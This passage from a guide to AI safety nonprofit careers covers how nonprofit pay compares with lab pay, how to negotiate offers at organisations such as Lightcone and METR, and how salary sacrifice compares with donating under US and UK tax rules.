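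Labs offer advantages that a nonprofit can't fully match, such as access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. 80,000 Hours rates lab work among the best ways to build a career in AI safety, especially for people just starting out. But it adds that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of hiring someone who still has a financial stake in a lab. Selling the shares would help.

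### What a person can afford

A pay cut is easier to accept when the job itself is better. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were looking for work and compared the offers each had received. He found that employers who let their scientists publish research offered roughly 20% to 25% less. The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide the trade-off between the two, but comparing offers to the same person removes most of that problem.

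The sample was small and covered one field, and employers that allow publication may differ in other ways, such as job security. Stern also measured the discount employers offered, which isn't the largest cut a scientist would accept. Even so, METR's 28% discount in the cautious case is close to Stern's range, while the typical nonprofit's 68% is far outside it. Lab safety researchers can often publish too, so a nonprofit has to offer something else, such as independence or a better choice of problems.

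The salary has to cover the bills, however good the work is. A single person in California would take home about $118,000 from a $178,000 salary, or just under $10,000 a month. That is comfortable for someone sharing a flat. A parent paying $4,500 a month in rent and $4,000 for childcare would have less than $1,500 left for everything else. People who have already bought a house or had children can't easily reduce those costs, as *Considerations on Compensation* points out, so they may have to turn down a job they would have taken five years earlier.

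Runway, the time a person could live on savings without a salary, matters more at a nonprofit because its funding may be less secure. Someone with $60,000 saved who spends $8,000 a month has a runway of seven and a half months. That might be enough time to find another job, but relying on it would be risky at an organisation whose only grant ends next year, particularly for someone with dependants.

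A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, however much they have saved. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible roles, but a small nonprofit may not have the staff or money to do so. Some nonprofit research organisations can hire outside the yearly H-1B lottery, which makes it easier to join them. Leaving can be harder, because a worker who has never been selected in the lottery usually needs to be selected before moving to a company.

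Someone who can't afford the nonprofit job now could work at a lab first and save. Saving one year of the $200,000 gap would add $50,000 a year to a nonprofit salary for four years. But people may get used to the money, and unvested shares always give them a reason to stay a little longer. Waiting also delays their safety work. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living person could arrive within a couple of years. If that happens, a year spent saving could use up half the time in which the research would be most useful.

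## How to negotiate a nonprofit offer

Someone who wants a nonprofit job and can afford to take it may still be able to improve the offer. The terms they can change depend on how the employer sets pay. An engineer who cites market rates could add tens of thousands of dollars to an offer from Lightcone but would gain nothing at AIM, which pays people according to need.

### What each pay rule leaves open

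Under Lightcone Infrastructure's 70% rule, a candidate can negotiate the estimate of what they could earn in industry. If Lightcone put an engineer's industry salary at $350,000, it would offer $245,000. If the engineer could show that $450,000 was more accurate, the offer would rise by $70,000 a year, to $315,000. Lightcone gave the example of a $315,000 salary for someone who could earn $450,000 in industry when it announced the policy.

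In 2021 Oliver Habryka had not settled on a way to estimate pay for senior candidates at Lightcone, but he expected to ask a third party or discuss the evidence with the candidate. A candidate can therefore ask which industry job Lightcone is using as a comparison, whether the estimate includes bonuses and shares, and who made it. California bars employers from asking applicants about their past pay, but applicants may volunteer it. Someone leaving a lab should probably do so, while someone leaving a badly paid academic post may prefer not to.

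One commenter worried that asking for offer letters would make people interview at companies they didn't want to join, or lead them to change their minds about joining Lightcone. Habryka thought it would be fine if they changed their minds. Even after offering people a job, he had told them to consider others seriously so that both sides could be confident in the choice. Mentioning a rival offer to Lightcone therefore seems safe. A candidate who doesn't want to spend weeks interviewing could ask for an independent estimate instead.

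A percentage rule may also be flexible. Another person who sets pay at around 70% of industry rates decides case by case, considering family and living costs. They would probably pay less than 70% to someone who could earn $300,000 in industry, and might match or exceed the industry salary of someone who could earn only $50,000.

At an employer with salary bands, the candidate can ask for a higher job level or a higher place within the band. In METR's general technical range, moving from a quarter of the way up to the middle adds $54,000 a year. The candidate's rent is irrelevant, but evidence of skill helps, such as having already run the kind of evaluation the team needs.

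Living costs such as rent are central to a pay request at AIM. AIM doesn't negotiate, so candidates can affect their pay mainly through the budget they prepare before requesting a figure. The most likely mistake is to leave out costs that don't arise every month, such as dental work, flights to see family or saving for old age.

Some employers won't move on salary. Recruiters noticed in May 2025 that more companies were calling their first offer "best and final", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Most Job Seekers Skip Negotiation*. The phrase may be a tactic, but even if the salary is final, a candidate can still ask about other terms.

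### Preparing a request

A candidate can start with the job advertisement and the employer's Form 990. If neither explains how the employer sets pay, the candidate can ask. They should then collect salaries for similar jobs, from other nonprofits if the employer uses pay bands and from industry if it offers a percentage of industry pay. These salaries can also help the employer. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* points out that US charities may pay only "reasonable" compensation and need evidence of comparable salaries to justify high ones.

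Competing offers are most useful when they arrive together, so a candidate who already has one can tell other employers its deadline and ask them to decide sooner. Inventing an offer, or threatening to take a lab job one would refuse, is a bad idea. The field is small enough that the lie may be discovered, and the manager may respond by telling the candidate to take the lab job.

Before negotiating, the candidate should use a monthly budget to work out the lowest salary they would accept. They don't have to reveal it. The employer may ask whether they would sign at a certain salary, and saying yes generally ends the negotiation, so it helps to know the answer beforehand.

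A candidate should ask for a specific salary and give reasons for it. An engineer with a $340,000 offer from METR might ask for $380,000, citing two years of experience testing models and a lab's offer of $425,000 in base salary. A hiring manager can take that to whoever controls the budget much more easily than a request for "something higher".

The last step is to get everything in writing before resigning from another job. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) found that about 40% of the tech job offers it covered were verbal, which makes them easier to withdraw. The written offer should include the salary, the level, and any promises about relocation, remote work or a later raise.

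### Terms besides salary

A nonprofit may agree to a one-time payment more readily than to a raise, which it has to fund every year. Lightcone promised a generous relocation package in its announcement to people moving to the Bay Area, and a candidate elsewhere can ask for something similar.

Pension contributions are easy to overlook, but a match as good as METR's can be worth more than a modest raise. Hours matter too, since a four-day week at full salary raises hourly pay by 25%.

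Remote work can be worth more than a raise. Someone who could work remotely and move from a $4,500-a-month flat to one at $2,500 would save $24,000 a year after tax, provided the employer doesn't cut pay in cheaper cities. Einav Hart, who studies negotiation at George Mason University, suggests offering trades such as giving up a small signing bonus in return for working from home. The candidate may care more about working from home, and the manager may be glad to save the money.

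Researchers should also ask how much computing power they will have and who approves its use. Someone used to a lab's resources might get more out of an extra $50,000 for experiments than out of a $10,000 raise, and wouldn't pay tax on the research budget.

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems are safe. It argues that mid-career hires can reasonably expect their employer to have at least two years of funding. Candidates can ask when the current grant ends and, if it ends next year, request severance pay. Three months' severance on a $240,000 salary is $60,000, which the employer pays only if it lets the person go. The person may get little of it, though, if the nonprofit runs out of money before closing. Someone on an H-1B visa may be better off asking for a longer notice period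 instead, because their 60 days to find a new sponsor usually begin when the employment ends.

A candidate who can't get more now can ask for a fixed review date. Industry pay changes quickly. The minimum for Anthropic's alignment role rose by $35,000 between January and March 2026. Under a 70% rule tied to that minimum, a nonprofit salary would have risen by $24,500 over the same period, but only if someone had recalculated it.

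### How often negotiation works

Nobody seems to have measured how often negotiating raises pay at AI safety nonprofits, or by how much. The closest evidence comes from Cullen and colleagues' study of American tech workers recruited through Levels.fyi. Among participants who received no special encouragement or help, 47.6% of those with offers tried to negotiate, and 48.2% of those who tried got more money. When an offer improved, total pay rose by an average of 13.9%, or about $34,800 a year.

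People with good prospects are probably more likely to negotiate, so these figures don't show what would happen if everyone did. The researchers therefore told a randomly chosen half of the job seekers that negotiating was normal and usually worked. This raised the share who negotiated by 7.3 percentage points and the share whose pay improved by 6.5 points, so most of the people it persuaded to negotiate seem to have got better pay.

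Nonprofit candidates will probably get smaller raises than the tech workers did, because the tech workers' pay included shares and a charity with a fixed budget or a pay formula has less room to increase an offer. Terms other than pay changed much less often, although that may be different at an employer that refuses to discuss salary. A candidate with rare skills has more bargaining power, especially at METR, which is short of people.

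The risk of losing the offer is harder to estimate. In answers to an optional question in the tech study, 1.9% of people reported backlash, such as an angry employer or a withdrawn offer. One estimate for university professors puts withdrawals at about 2% of negotiations. *But what if I lose the offer?* (Hart, Bear and Ren, 2024) asked hiring managers about the offers they had made over their careers. The managers had made an average of 26.9 offers each and had withdrawn 1.73 of them after a candidate negotiated, according to George Mason University (2024).

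The managers recalled withdrawing an average of 1.73 out of 26.9 offers, or 6.4%. Candidates in the study expected withdrawals to be much more common, and the university presents the numbers as reassuring. But the 6.4% includes offers that nobody tried to negotiate. If half the candidates negotiated, about 13% of those who did lost the offer. The managers' memories may be unreliable, and a few harsh managers could have raised the average. A polite request for a specific sum is probably safer than these figures suggest, though the risk isn't negligible.

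Suppose a candidate asks for an extra $20,000 a year, has a 50% chance of getting it and plans to stay for two years. The expected gain is $20,000. If asking carries a 2% chance of losing the offer, it is worthwhile unless the loss would cost them more than $1 million. At a 13% chance, that threshold falls to about $154,000. Someone with another good offer can therefore ask freely, while someone whose visa depends on this job might first check whether the salary is open to discussion.

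Hart also warns against damaging the relationship to win a negotiation. A parent who bullies a babysitter into a low rate may get one who doesn't want to look after the children. A new employee will work with the hiring manager for years, so it is rarely worth going back a third time for another $5,000.

### Whether to ask for less

Some candidates are reluctant to negotiate with a nonprofit because a higher salary leaves it less money for other things. Austin Chen, co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, thinks they should negotiate. Chen points out that employees don't have exactly the same values as their employer and its donors, and treats negotiation as a trade between them. For example, an engineer who cares as much about farm animals as about AI safety might donate part of a higher salary to animal welfare, which the employer's donors won't fund. Chen also considers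 savings important, and finds it ludicrous that people who have worked for effective altruism organisations for years worry about their bills.

Donors who gave money for safety research might object to funding an engineer's gifts to animal charities. They would have more reason to object if the nonprofit lost the engineer by refusing to pay a fair salary. Chen's argument works best when the employer would still get a bargain at the higher salary. Chen also accepts that trust between colleagues can be worth far more than $10,000.

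After funding for effective altruism fell in 2022, one writer argued for taking less pay and announced that they were cutting their own salary to the minimum wage. Good projects were going unfunded and people were losing their jobs, so the writer reasoned that staff who could manage on less might save a colleague's job or fund more alignment research by taking a pay cut. The writer made exceptions for people who would face hardship or become less productive, and for people who were much better than the next-best candidate and might leave if paid less. If 20 researchers each gave up $20,000, their employer could hire two more at $200,000 each. The argument is weaker at an organisation that already has money for jobs it can't fill.

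Some candidates consider offering to work for much less than the advertised pay. In *Should I tell EA orgs I'll work for much less than advertised?*, a job seeker in Johannesburg said they could live very comfortably on about $15,000 a year after tax, while the jobs they wanted paid $40,000 to $100,000. They wondered whether undercutting other applicants would be wrong.

Several people who replied thought offering to work for less could backfire. An employer might take it as a sign of low ability, or keep an underperforming worker because they were cheap. If the person left, the nonprofit might not have the budget to replace them. Many organisations also have pay policies that rule it out. The job seeker worried that applicants would undercut each other, which would favour people with family money. An applicant can avoid most of these problems by not discussing pay until the employer has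 chosen them. Offering to take less makes more sense at a new organisation that couldn't otherwise afford to hire anyone.

Low pay can also make a charity look more efficient than it is. Suppose a charity spends $400,000 a year and pays its two founders $35,000 each, when the market rate for their jobs is $90,000. At market salaries, the same work would cost $510,000, so the $400,000 figure will mislead donors who compare the charity with one that pays full salaries. Counting the $110,000 difference as a donation from the founders would correct this. The problem matters less in AI safety, where few donors calculate a cost per result.

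Pressure on colleagues is a more serious concern, particularly when a leader takes the pay cut. Habryka kept his salary among the lowest at Lightcone, mostly to show staff and donors that he wasn't working for the money, and later gave it up entirely. That may reassure donors, but a junior employee could reasonably wonder whether asking for a raise would look greedy. Lightcone's 70% rule gives junior employees some protection, because it entitles them to a salary that doesn't depend on what Habryka earns.

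Low pay also risks burnout. The engineer in the last section did research worth $900,000 a year. If a $20,000 pay cut made them anxious enough to get 3% less done, the lost research would be worth $27,000, more than the nonprofit saved.

### Giving up $20,000 or donating it

An employee who wants to give $20,000 a year can either accept a lower salary, known informally as salary sacrifice, or take the full salary and donate. The table compares the two under 2026 tax rules. The American is a single Californian on $180,000 who already itemises deductions. They pay 24% federal income tax, 9.3% state income tax and 7.65% payroll tax on the last $20,000, and the employer pays another 7.65%. Federal tax relief covers only the part of a year's gifts above 0.5% of income, which is $900 here.

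The British employee earns £90,000 in England and donates £15,000, a similar amount. On that £15,000 of salary, the employee pays 40% income tax and 2% national insurance, and the employer pays 15% national insurance. To make the donation, the employee gives £12,000, the charity claims another £3,000 through Gift Aid, and the employee gets £3,000 back from the tax authority.

| | Salary sacrifice | Taking the pay and donating |
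|---|---|---|
| US: money for charity | $21,530 | $20,000 |
| US: cost to the employee | $11,810 | $13,556 |
| UK: money for charity | £17,250 | £15,000 |
| UK: cost to the employee | £8,700 | £9,000 |

Salary sacrifice produces about 24% more for charity per dollar of lost take-home pay in the American case, and 19% more per pound in the British one. The advantage is larger for an American who doesn't normally itemise, because claiming the gift means giving up the standard deduction of $16,100. Donors may do better by giving away investments that have risen in value, since they can avoid tax on the gain. Habryka gave Lightcone about $300,000 from cryptocurrency this way.

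Sacrificing salary saves tax, but the employer then decides how to spend the money, and a large funder might respond to the lower costs by making a smaller grant. An employee who takes the salary and donates can choose any eligible charity and switch the next year. An American who thinks another charity would use the money more than 24% better should take the salary and donate. A lower salary can also reduce employer pension contributions. With an 8% match, a $20,000 cut loses the employee up to $1,600 a year. The employee should agree to the sacrifice before earning the money, or the tax authority may treat it as income anyway.

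The two methods may also count differently towards a giving pledge. The best-known pledge, run by Giving What We Can, is to give 10% of lifetime income to effective charities. Salary given up by leaving a better-paid job doesn't count towards it, according to Giving What We Can's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* An engineer who turns down $550,000 for a job at $178,000 still owes $17,800 a year.

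Giving What We Can staff said informally in Adams's *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week* (2024) that salary sacrifice can count towards the organisation's pledge if the employee believes their employer is at least as good a use of the money as any other charity, and can have the full salary whenever they want it. Being confident that they could have negotiated more isn't enough. Someone who wants a sacrifice to count should therefore negotiate the full salary first, get it written into the contract, and then ask to be paid less.
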